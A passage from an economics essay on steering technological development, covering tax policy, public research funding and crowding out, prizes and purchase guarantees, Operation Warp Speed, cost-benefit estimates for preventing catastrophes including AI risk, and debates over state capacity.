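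The calculation treats a 1% cut in the tax as if it were a 1% increase in what people keep. At a tax rate of 34%, a 1% cut raises the share people keep from 66% to 66.34%, an increase of only about 0.5%. With this correction, the tax cut costs about $4.7 million per patent, and the research grants look cheaper. Both estimates are rough, and a tax cut has benefits besides patents.

Bell, Chetty and colleagues, in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, are more sceptical about tax cuts. The John Locke Foundation's blog post *Tax cuts, innovation, and economic growth* (2019), which nonetheless defends such cuts, quotes their conclusion that tax changes "have no impact on the decisions of star inventors", who matter most for total innovation. In their model, exposing more people to innovation, for instance through mentoring, could do much more to increase it. Their conclusion about star inventors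 conflicts less with the historical evidence than it first appears, because that evidence covers a much broader group. Akcigit and colleagues found that higher personal taxes made inventors less likely to produce patents with at least ten citations, but about four in ten active inventors produced such patents in any three-year period.

Tabarrok's argument assumes that inventors deserve a larger reward, which is a weakness when the argument is applied to differential technological development. The assumption is true of most inventions, but the maker of a dangerous technology may collect a small benefit while imposing a larger harm on everyone else, as in Bostrom's example. More patents are therefore not necessarily an improvement if some of them are for dangerous technologies. Still, a broad tax also prevents harmless inventions, and that is a real loss. In *Taxation and Innovation*, Akcigit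 and Stantcheva (2022) report that the American states with the most innovation also grew fastest between 1900 and 2000.

### What the state adds to the mix

Since a uniform tax leaves the balance roughly where it was, any improvement has to come from how the government spends the revenue. The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Private organisations do 100 units of dangerous research and 5 units of protective research, a ratio of 20 to 1. A general tax cuts both by 5%. (If research falls in line with patents, and the response is the 0.8% that Akcigit and colleagues estimated for individual inventors, this would take an increase of about four percentage points in a tax rate of 34%.)

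| Invented case | Dangerous research | Protective research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| General tax, no public research | 95 | 4.75 | 20 to 1 |
| General tax, and the state adds 2 dangerous and 1 protective | 97 | 5.75 | about 17 to 1 |
| General tax, and the state adds 30 dangerous and 1 protective | 125 | 5.75 | about 22 to 1 |
| Targeted tax that cuts only dangerous research by 5% | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |

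The state in the fourth row spends exactly as much on protection as the state in the third, but it also runs a large weapons programme or backs a risky industry for the sake of growth. In general, if the state adds G units of dangerous research and g units of protective research, the ratio falls only when

G / g < 20.

The state could fund ten units of dangerous research for every protective one and still improve the balance, because private research leans even further towards danger. If private research were less lopsided, the state would have to fund a larger share of protective research to improve the balance. The table also assumes that each unit of public research adds a full unit to the total, although some of it may displace private work.

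The targeted tax improves the ratio even before the government spends the revenue. If the revenue paid for one more unit of protective research, the ratio would fall to about 16 to 1. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend the same combination of a tax and a subsidy for the climate. It depends on officials being able to tell dangerous research from protective research.

### Whether protection arrives in time

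The risk may depend on whether protection exists when the danger arrives, which the ratio doesn't measure. Suppose that the dangerous technology appears after 1,000 units of research and the protection after 60, with research continuing every year at the rates in the table. Without the tax, the danger arrives in year 10 and the protection in year 12, leaving people exposed for two years. The general tax alone delays both and lengthens the gap to about 2.1 years, even though the ratio stays the same. If the state also adds two dangerous units and one protective unit each year, the gap shrinks to about six weeks. If it instead adds thirty dangerous units and one protective unit, the danger arrives in year 8 and the gap grows to about 2.4 years.

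If the protection requires only 40 units, it comes before the danger in every row of the table. If it requires 200, even the best public mix in the table leaves people exposed for more than 24 years. A small improvement in the balance may therefore help a lot when the protection and the danger would arrive close together, and very little when they would arrive far apart. Real research is less predictable than this, and some defences cannot begin until scientists understand what they are defending against.

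In the climate model, each year of delay also lets dirty technology extend its lead, so the policy has to last longer once it starts. With ε at 3, if dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones when the government acts, the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues implies that the economy needs about 15 years to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in five. If dirty machines are four times as good, it needs about 25. When ε is 10 and people give future welfare nearly the same weight as their own, waiting ten years reduces welfare as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption. The model assumes that damage builds up gradually and that clean technology can replace dirty technology. A pathogen could do its damage suddenly, and a late start could mean that the vaccine isn't ready when someone releases it.

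## Can public research money change what gets invented?

The invented table in the previous section assumed that every unit of research a government pays for adds a full unit to the total. But scientists take years to train, so at first most of the people a new programme hires will already be working on something else. Economists call it crowding out when public spending displaces private spending in this way. Whether it is bad for DTD depends on what the scientists would otherwise have done.

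### Grants, prizes and purchase guarantees

A grant pays for research in advance. A prize goes to whoever reaches a stated goal, and a purchase guarantee commits a government to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it. All three can attract firms to work that the market doesn't reward, but prizes and purchase guarantees leave more of the risk of failure with the firm than grants do.

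Suppose (the figures are invented) that a vaccine against a pathogen nobody has released would cost a firm C = $500 million to develop. It has a probability q = 0.25 of working, and if it works, the few customers who want it in advance would pay V = $400 million. The firm goes ahead only if

qV > C,

and here qV is just $100 million. A grant of $400 million would close the gap. So would a guarantee that added $1.6 billion to the firm's sales, because the firm has one chance in four of collecting it. On average both cost the government $400 million. With the grant, taxpayers lose the money if the vaccine fails. With the guarantee, they pay nothing for a failure and a great deal for a success.

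The firm also has to believe the guarantee. Once the firm has spent its $500 million, the government could save money by haggling over the price, and a firm that expected only an even chance of being paid would want a promise twice as large. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, solved the problem with a very accurate timekeeper, but he spent years in dispute over the reward. Still, the offer was open to anyone, which is useful when officials can't tell who has the best idea.

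Prizes and guarantees require officials to describe the result they want. Officials can describe a vaccine, but they can hardly describe the basic biology that might lead to one, so grants suit early research better. A guarantee may also come too late to affect invention. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poorer countries. Firms had already nearly finished developing such vaccines, so the promise did more for production than for invention.

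### When the money goes into wages

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used an American household survey to study how scientists' pay responded to government research spending. Because the number of scientists changes little in the short run, a significant fraction of any increase in spending went into higher wages. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column, says the study covered 1968 to 1994. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, gained most, while mining and civil engineers, according to the column, did not.

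Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because some of the money raises the pay of existing scientists instead of funding more research. If the usual estimate for a programme is 100 units of research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77.

Firms that receive no public money also have to match the higher wages. Goolsbee gives the example of a computer manufacturer that must pay electrical engineers more because the government is hiring them, and so can afford less research of its own.

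More people can train as scientists if research spending lasts, but this takes years. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer 2001) argued that paying for more research works only if the education system supplies the people to do it. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens 2023) found that after an increase in American nondefence research budgets, the number of working researchers rose over the following three to eight years, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering peaked after about ten. A government that wants protection against a technology expected in five years will therefore mostly have to use the scientists it already has.

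### Whose work gets displaced

In the previous section's example, private organisations do 100 units of dangerous research and 5 of protective research. Suppose the government now pays for one unit of protective research, leaving aside the tax that funds it. The result depends on where the scientists come from.

| Source of the scientists (invented case) | Dangerous research | Protective research | Ratio |
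|---|---|---|---|
| New graduates, or people doing harmless unrelated work | 100 | 6 | 16.7 to 1 |
| Private dangerous research | 99 | 6 | 16.5 to 1 |
| Private protective research | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |

A unit of publicly funded protective research brings no benefit if it crowds out another unit of protective research. Crowding out a unit of dangerous research helps, but only slightly, because one unit is a small part of a large field. The effect on timing is similar. If the danger arrives after 1,000 units of research and the protection after 60, removing one dangerous unit a year delays the danger by about five weeks, while adding one protective unit a year brings the protection forward by two years.

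Government hiring could delay dangerous research more in a field with few experts. If only three laboratories in the world could carry out a dangerous experiment, hiring two of them to work on vaccines might delay it considerably. By raising wages, this hiring could also discourage dangerous projects that the government never hires from, though a rich company can usually outbid a small protective start-up for staff.

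A weapons programme can instead take people away from protective work. This may have happened in Goolsbee's data, where the largest pay rises were in occupations close to defence.

### Evidence on private research

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that public research funding increased private research spending, both in industries across OECD countries and in French firms. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may support industries that are about to grow anyway. The economists therefore used changes in defence research spending, which depend heavily on politics and military needs, to predict how much public money each industry would receive. In an earlier version of the paper, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Research employment also rose,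 so the extra money didn't only go to higher pay.

Both this result and Goolsbee's could be right. If aircraft makers with new contracts hire engineers from car makers, research rises in aircraft and falls in cars. A comparison between the two industries would include the gain in aircraft, and the loss in cars could make that gain look larger. For DTD, the loss matters if those engineers had been working on something protective.

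Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid this problem by studying the whole American economy from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed the history of every major change in research budgets at five federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to find those that businesses had not anticipated and that had no other obvious link to productivity. They then followed the economy for up to fifteen years after each change.

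These estimates measure research as a stock that grows with spending and shrinks as knowledge becomes outdated. For each dollar added to the federal nondefence stock, the private stock rose by up to 20 cents. For each dollar added to the defence stock, the private stock rose by 85 cents after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been.

Fieldhouse and Mertens find that when extra nondefence research raised the government's total research stock by 1%, it raised business productivity by about 0.2%, mostly eight to fifteen years later. They estimate the return at 140% to 210%, so an extra dollar of research stock adds roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year while it keeps its value. Their estimates for defence research vary too much to support a conclusion. They suggest that secrecy may keep other firms from using military discoveries,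 and that defence money goes largely to developing particular products. Up to 66 cents of an extra defence dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of an extra nondefence dollar went to basic research, which tends to have wider uses.

These are impressive returns, but productivity is a poor measure of safety. A profitable technology raises productivity even if it adds to the risk of catastrophe, while a vaccine that goes unused because no outbreak happens does not. Classifying a discovery means fewer businesses benefit from it, but may also give fewer people the means to do harm.

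High returns haven't protected research budgets either. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), a commentary from an American technology-policy institute, reports that federal research spending fell by 60% as a share of GDP over the last three major rounds of deficit reduction. More than a quarter of all the cuts came from research. A protective programme that needs twenty years of steady funding would have to last through several elections and probably at least one round of deficit reduction.

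### Choosing the topic

To steer technology, a government has to influence what scientists work on as well as how much they do. The NIH is a useful test because it divides its money among diseases. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compares research areas using the way the NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute funds the highest-scoring ones in order until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of similar quality, so an area with more of them above it receives extra money by chance.

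An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms in related work. The count includes patents that don't cite the funded research, so if public money had only replaced private effort, the result would have been close to zero. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to a little over five. A simpler comparison with more statistical power gave 3.2. At 2.7, each patent costs about $3.7 million, which is more than in Tabarrok's comparison but less than the corrected cost of his tax cut.

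Many of these patents were for other diseases. Azoulay and colleagues estimated 1.4 additional patents in the disease area that received the money and 2.2 in other areas. They give the example of research on cell division in frog embryos, which a cancer institute might fund and which may also help people who study ageing. This is good for public health, but it is a concern for a government that wants to advance only the protective uses of a field. A better understanding of how a virus infects cells could help both a vaccine designer and someone trying to make the virus more harmful.

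Their method also relies on applications that scientists had already submitted, so it can't show how many people would change topic for money. In *Scientist led or mission oriented?*, Myers (2019) studied this directly, using cases where the NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and invited proposals. He looked at which scientists applied, how much money was available and how similar the subject was to their previous publications. From this he estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, far more than any common NIH grant provides.

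He also compared scientists who won grants with those whose equally good proposals lost because budgets were tighter. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years. In the climate model, a temporary push can be enough to produce a lasting change, but an academic scientist whose grant ends may return to an old subject.

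The full text of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) reports a more hopeful result, that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than cover the cost of switching. The American Economic Association, in a note on the study, emphasises that scientists respond much more to funding calls that resemble their current work. A government could therefore save money by first approaching experts in the closest fields. For a vaccine against an engineered virus, these may include people who study how viruses become more dangerous, whom supporters of DTD would like to move into safer research.

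### The wartime research office

During the Second World War, many American scientists quickly changed what they worked on. President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in June 1941 and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge. The office spent roughly half a billion dollars during the war on more than two thousand contracts with universities and companies. It ran few laboratories itself and instead repaid the costs of the work, including overheads. The scientists generally stayed with their own institutions or joined new laboratories that universities managed.

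The largest of these, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed radar that helped Allied forces find aircraft and submarines. Other contractors worked on malaria drugs and on a fuse that made anti-aircraft shells explode near their target. The office also supported early research on the atomic bomb before the army took over. It therefore advanced both protective and extremely dangerous technology under the same director and with the same kind of contract.

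Penicillin is the clearest protective success. Alexander Fleming had described it in 1929, but in the middle of 1942 the United States had only enough for a handful of patients. By the Normandy landings in June 1944 it could supply the Allied wounded. The office put a great deal of effort into making penicillin chemically, but this produced no usable process during the war. Growing the mould in large tanks, with help from an Agriculture Department laboratory, several drug companies and other government agencies, worked much better. The programme could back a method that failed and still get penicillin because people were pursuing another method at the same time.

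Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Gross and Sampat (2023), who found that wartime research programmes helped technology clusters grow and stimulated innovation in the long run.

The office needed money, but it spent only about a quarter of what the atomic bomb project cost. It also needed people who could judge scientific proposals, and Bush and his colleagues knew the leading researchers personally. The war helped in ways that money and expertise could not easily match in peacetime. Many physicists left their own subjects because they wanted to win the war, so the office didn't have to pay anything like Myers's switching costs. The armed forces were also certain to want a radar set that worked. A peacetime agency with the same budget, adjusted for inflation, would probably get fewer researchers to change subjects.

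### The semiconductor and the sceptics

The economist Murray Weidenbaum thought governments should not choose commercial technologies. His *A New Technology Policy for the United States?* lists expensive American failures, including a $3 billion attempt to make synthetic fuels, a supersonic airliner and the Clinch River breeder reactor. He argues that public money goes to older companies with political influence, while new firms that might have better ideas don't know how to lobby for it.

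His example of an important invention from outside the subsidised programmes is the transistor, developed at Bell Labs, the civilian research arm of the American telephone company. During the war, the government funded research on germanium and silicon at thirty to forty laboratories to improve radar components. But the military gave Bell Labs no grant for semiconductor research until after it had invented the transistor.

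The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. The wartime programme had studied the materials that Bell Labs later used, so public money may have made the invention easier even though the inventors didn't receive it. Azoulay and colleagues count such indirect benefits for the same reason. Weidenbaum's argument is stronger as a claim that officials can't pick the winning laboratory. But a government that funds widely and publishes the results doesn't have to pick one, although publishing dangerous research widely is a risk.

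Weidenbaum also cites Frank Lichtenberg, who found that government research contributed less to productivity than private research and might even reduce it. Fieldhouse and Mertens found far more favourable results for nondefence research. Their results for defence research were weak, which may partly explain why earlier studies that combined the two had discouraging results.

Most of the failures on Weidenbaum's list were meant to become commercial products. If synthetic fuel had been cheaper than oil, firms could have made money from it without help. Protection against rare catastrophes often has no commercial market, so private investors would neglect some of it if the choice were left to them, as he advises. His warning about political influence still applies. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, adds that it is hard to reward programme managers for choosing projects that firms wouldn't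 pay for themselves. A manager who needs visible successes has an incentive to choose projects that would have succeeded without public money.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, combined most of the instruments above. The government announced it in May 2020 with about $10 billion, and its budget grew to roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led it with Gustave Perna, an army general. They spread the money across several companies and three ways of making a vaccine because nobody knew which would work.

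Moderna received close to $1 billion for development and then a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, though its German partner, BioNTech, received some from the German government. Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses on condition that regulators first approved or authorised the vaccine, which was close to a pure purchase guarantee. The programme also paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were still running, so that people could have a successful vaccine months earlier. The government would have thrown away the doses of any vaccine that failed.

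American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and the Moderna vaccine a week later, about seven months after the programme began. Both had prevented around 95% of symptomatic cases in their trials. Other vaccines the programme backed did less well. One from Sanofi and GSK needed reformulating after weak results in older people, and Novavax's vaccine wasn't authorised in the United States until 2022.

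The programme mainly made large trials and large-scale production happen sooner, which is what DTD requires when a danger has already arrived. It did not invent either vaccine. Moderna gave the first trial volunteer a dose in March, two months before the programme was announced, and both companies used years of earlier research on messenger RNA and the coronavirus spike protein, much of it publicly funded. Pfizer would very likely have continued without an American order.

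Competence mattered in choosing the vaccines and deciding to run steps in parallel, but it was less evident in getting vaccines to people. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

The emergency also made vaccines easier to develop. Companies could expect enormous demand, tens of thousands of people volunteered for trials, and the virus spread so fast that the trials produced answers within months. Politicians could spend $18 billion on products that might fail without explaining why anyone needed them. None of this was true a few years earlier, when research on vaccines for the related SARS virus had lost momentum because the outbreak was over. The United States could easily have afforded more of that research. By the time regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, the disease had killed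 nearly 300,000 Americans.

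## Does steering technology require a larger state or a more competent one?

A protective programme that fits within an existing budget doesn't require a larger state, so its cost matters. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that cost for the United States using cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. They exclude the distant future from the calculation to make a case that voters would accept even if they cared only about themselves and people they know.

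### The price of prevention

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the probability they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83.

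That leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk stays constant. Since five billion people are at least five ninths of the world's population, an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. No catastrophe of this size has happened before, so the estimates are judgements, and Shulman and Thornley consider the AI estimates the most speculative.

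Shulman and Thornley then propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. The pandemic measures would cost about $300 billion over ten years. Nuclear measures and AI would get up to $10 billion each, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. The total is about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion in case costs run higher.

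To put a value on the benefit, they need a price for a life. Economists get one from what people pay to avoid small dangers. If 10,000 workers each accept $700 less in wages to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then together they give up $7 million to prevent one expected death, and $7 million is the value of a statistical life. The benefit of the package is

r × (5/9) × N × V / (1 + d)^10,

where r is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe this decade, N is the American population of 330 million, V is the value of a statistical life, and d is the rate at which the government discounts future benefits.

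Shulman and Thornley set r at 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and receives the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit comes to $646 billion, well above the cost.

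This calculation does not use the 17%. That figure matters only because it makes r believable, since 0.1 percentage points is about one twentieth of the risk for the decade. Shulman and Thornley defend r by asking people to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they think is a low bar. But if r is 0.05 percentage points and everything else stays the same, the benefit falls to $323 billion and the package fails the test, because it breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points.

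Their other assumptions are cautious. Raising the value of a life to $11.8 million, the department's main figure, would alone increase the benefit to about $1.1 trillion, and lowering the discount rate to 3% would alone increase it to about $945 billion. They also think 0.5 is a better estimate of r, which would make the package worth several times its cost.

The pandemic measures can also be justified without guessing about unprecedented disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This is the most convincing part of the case because it relies on the observed frequency and cost of such pandemics.

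### Jones's much larger bill

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its price, while Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much it is best to spend on a single danger. He starts with a rough calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the payment comes to roughly 5% of GDP annually.

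His model makes this more exact. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with a probability δ that falls as spending rises, or life continues. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 for an average American. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right side is 1.8%.

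In his full model, Jones assumes that safety spending can lower a 1% risk to 0.5% at most, and that spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to Jones's assumptions | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
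|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value a future generation as large as their own | 29.5 |

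More effective spending does not always justify a bigger budget. When spending equal to a year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the first row because reducing the risk takes less money.

Every answer in the table is large, but Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By his approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth in the original case, so the best amount would be zero if safety work were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

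The result therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which, as with Gan's deadlines, nobody has measured. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

The two sums also imply very different effects of spending on risk. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of American GDP. In Jones's original case, spending that much on AI for ten years would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect their package to reduce it by at least 0.1. They consider different dangers, and the cheapest precautions may achieve far more per dollar than later ones. Still, a twentyfold difference shows how little is known about the most important input, which is how much a given amount of spending reduces risk.

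Jones's model also has no limit on the supply of researchers. The United States spends about 3.5% of GDP on all research, so spending 15.8% on AI safety alone would be more than four times that. If Goolsbee is right about scientists' wages, much of an increase that large and sudden would go into higher pay.

But spending in Jones's sense need not come from a government budget. He notes that Americans "spent" 4% of GDP on reducing deaths from Covid-19 by giving up economic activity. A rule that delayed a profitable but dangerous AI system would impose the same kind of cost. It would require little tax revenue, but officials would have to be capable of writing and enforcing it.

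### New taxes or different priorities

In the 2024 fiscal year the American federal government spent about $6.8 trillion and collected $4.9 trillion. Defence took roughly $850 billion, and interest on the national debt took slightly more.

Shulman and Thornley's package would add about 0.6% to federal spending, an increase the United States could fund without raising any tax rate. *State Capacity* (Lindsey 2021) cites a Treasury estimate that people and businesses fail to pay about $600 billion a year of the tax they owe. Collecting one fifteenth of that would pay for the whole package. The Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years for the largest item, pandemic preparedness. Congress did not provide it, even after Covid-19 had killed about a million Americans, and a lack of revenue is a poor explanation for that decision.

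The smallest of Jones's sums, 1% of GDP, could also come from changed spending priorities, though with much harder cuts elsewhere. It is about $290 billion a year, a third of the defence budget. His average of 8.1% is about $2.3 trillion, more than Congress appropriates each year for defence and every other discretionary programme combined. The 15.8% in his original case would take more than nine tenths of federal revenue. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, from the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, puts that last sum at four times American defence spending, but on the 2024 figures it is more than five times.

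Sums like these would require new taxes or enormous borrowing, but other countries already collect comparable shares of GDP in tax. If Americans paid for the 8.1% entirely through tax, their tax ratio would rise from 25.6% of GDP to 33.7%, just below the OECD average. Even the 15.8% would leave it below Denmark's. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Danish taxes fund health care, pensions and education, while this spending would slightly reduce the risk of a disaster that many Americans don't expect.

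Shulman and Thornley think there is a political limit to what a democracy will pay. They consider paying researchers large salaries to work on something other than dangerous technology to be beyond that limit, though it would suit DTD very well. A government that adopted every such measure for the sake of the distant future would have to raise taxes, particularly on consumption, and cut programmes such as Social Security. They expect it would lose most citizens' support. They would prefer a government that funds whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and argue that this would achieve almost as much.

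### What comes with a larger government

Higher taxes might also slow economic growth, which in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model delays the time when people want to buy more safety. In *Government Size and Growth*, Bergh and Henrekson (2011) surveyed peer-reviewed studies published after 2000 that followed rich countries over time and measured total taxes or total spending. They chose these criteria because earlier studies had reached contradictory results, partly by mixing rich and poor countries and measuring government in different ways. In five of the seven studies they found, larger government went with slower growth. An increase of ten percentage points in government's share of GDP went with annual growth that was half a percentage point to one point lower.

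If that relationship held, new taxes worth 8.1% of GDP would leave the economy about 4% to 8% smaller after ten years. This is better treated as a warning than a forecast. Bergh or Henrekson co-wrote two of the five studies, and one of the two dissenting studies found a weaker link when it included only OECD members. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a recession raises spending on unemployment benefits while shrinking GDP. Taxes are better evidence, since revenue usually rises faster than income in a boom. That should make high taxes appear to accompany fast growth, yet some studies found the opposite. Even so, Bergh and Henrekson call it "close to conceptually meaningless" to discuss the effect of government size as a single cause.

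How a government spends the money matters more. One of the five studies found that public investment was associated with faster growth, and transfers and government consumption with slower growth. Research spending is probably closer to investment, as Fieldhouse and Mertens's results for nondefence research suggest. A tax rise that funded vaccine research might therefore reduce growth less than the average tax rise in the survey, and possibly not at all.

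Kenworthy (2017) examined whether bigger governments are less effective by comparing government spending as a share of GDP with the World Bank's government effectiveness scores in the rich democracies in 2014. The scores draw on expert and public opinion of public services, the civil service and the quality of policy. The correlation was −0.14, so size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores. Kenworthy found that government size had similarly weak relationships with government debt and with competition among firms.

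He was answering people who believe that big government means bad government, and his comparison is evidence against that view. It is equally evidence against the view that raising taxes makes officials more competent. However, a comparison of so few countries in a single year could easily miss a moderate relationship in either direction. It also can't show what would happen if a particular country expanded its government. In addition, people may give a government high scores simply because their country is prosperous.

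Denmark, Finland and Sweden tax heavily and still make it easy to start and run a business, while Italy, Belgium and France also spend heavily but make it harder. The United States spends less than most, but its health programmes and tax code are extremely complicated. Kenworthy blames the structure of American government, in which many people can demand a special exemption in return for not blocking a law. Yet Social Security is one of the country's largest programmes and one of its simplest. A safety agency could likewise be simple or complicated whatever the size of its budget.

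### Strong, but how large?

Several writers who distrust big government still want a capable one. The economist Tyler Cowen named this position State Capacity Libertarianism in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), where he says that "a strong state is distinct from a very large or tyrannical state". Cowen thinks Denmark should have a smaller government, though he counts it among the freer and more secure places in the world. He also thinks many American failures come from too little state capacity, and his examples include climate change, poor schools and low-quality public spending.

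Cowen argues more for changing the government's priorities than for higher taxes or small government. He wants the government to compare spending on transfers, such as pensions, with spending on things like research and infrastructure, and he suspects that the latter would often be the better use of money. He says his followers are more likely than other libertarians to support science subsidies. He also warns that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, citing past increases in Germany and Japan.

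Lindsey, who wrote for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, agrees that quality matters more than size. But he accepts a large welfare state and wants the federal government to employ more people. In 2021 it had about 2.1 million civilian employees, only slightly more than in 1960, although its spending had grown fivefold after inflation. It spent about as much on contractors as on its own payroll, and Lindsey argues that agencies had too few staff to check the contractors' work. The shortage may have worsened in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce by more than 200,000.

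If the government hired 10,000 more scientists, safety inspectors and contract managers for DTD at a full cost of $250,000 each, it would spend another $2.5 billion a year, less than 0.04% of federal spending. Congress could fund this out of almost any budget, but it would also have to change the rules on hiring, firing and pay that, according to Lindsey, make it hard for agencies to attract and keep qualified people. He also reports that federal information-technology workers over 50 outnumbered those under 30 by 19 to 1.

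Collecting unpaid tax would also raise revenue without a higher tax rate. Better administration would then produce a larger government, at least as economists measure it. Supporters of higher taxes might hope for the reverse, that a larger government would be better administered.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that any of this amounts to a theory. Writing on Econlib, he points out that researchers often measure state capacity by tax revenue per person. If they then find that countries with high capacity grow faster, he argues, they have merely found that "big government is good for growth", and the talk of capacity adds nothing. The measure also doesn't suit people like Cowen, who want a state that could do great things but usually taxes lightly, because such a state would score low on it.

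Caplan also objects that if a government's success is the only evidence of its capacity, then capacity cannot explain the success. He illustrates this in Bet On It's *"State Capacity" is Sleight of Hand* with an invented theory that "social capacity" makes countries rich, whose proponent cites a country's wealth as evidence of its social capacity. According to Econlib, even if researchers find an independent measure of capacity, they must show that it has an effect separate from wealth, social trust and everything else that successful countries share.

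Mark Koyama, a colleague of Caplan's who has surveyed the research on state capacity, replied in *Koyama Responds on State Capacity* that rule-of-law indexes inspire little confidence once one looks at how researchers construct them. Tax revenue, he argues, is at least a real quantity. This is a fair defence of using tax data in history, where little else survives, but it doesn't answer Caplan's point about a low-tax state with great unused capacity.

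Besley and Persson's model offers a better answer, because it treats capacity as a ceiling on tax rates. A state that raises high revenue must have at least that much capacity, but a state that raises little may be taxing below its ceiling. Caplan accepts the point about high revenue, since nobody can do what is beyond their capacity. Researchers can also judge capacity by efficiency, for instance by the share of tax owed that a state collects. A larger government doesn't automatically score better on that measure.

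*Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism* reports another criticism of Cowen, Geloso and Salter's argument that the absence of rich countries with weak states is survivorship bias. If stronger neighbours conquered the rich places that had weak states, the rich countries that survived would all have strong states even if that strength had done nothing to make them rich. This is a reason to doubt that state capacity causes growth. It is less of an objection to DTD, which needs a government that can inspect laboratories and buy vaccines whether or not doing so makes the country richer.

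### A test in 2020

To avoid a circular argument, researchers have to measure a government's abilities before seeing how it performs. Covid-19 provided such a test. The 2019 Global Health Security Index had scored countries on their readiness for an epidemic, ranking the United States first and Britain second.

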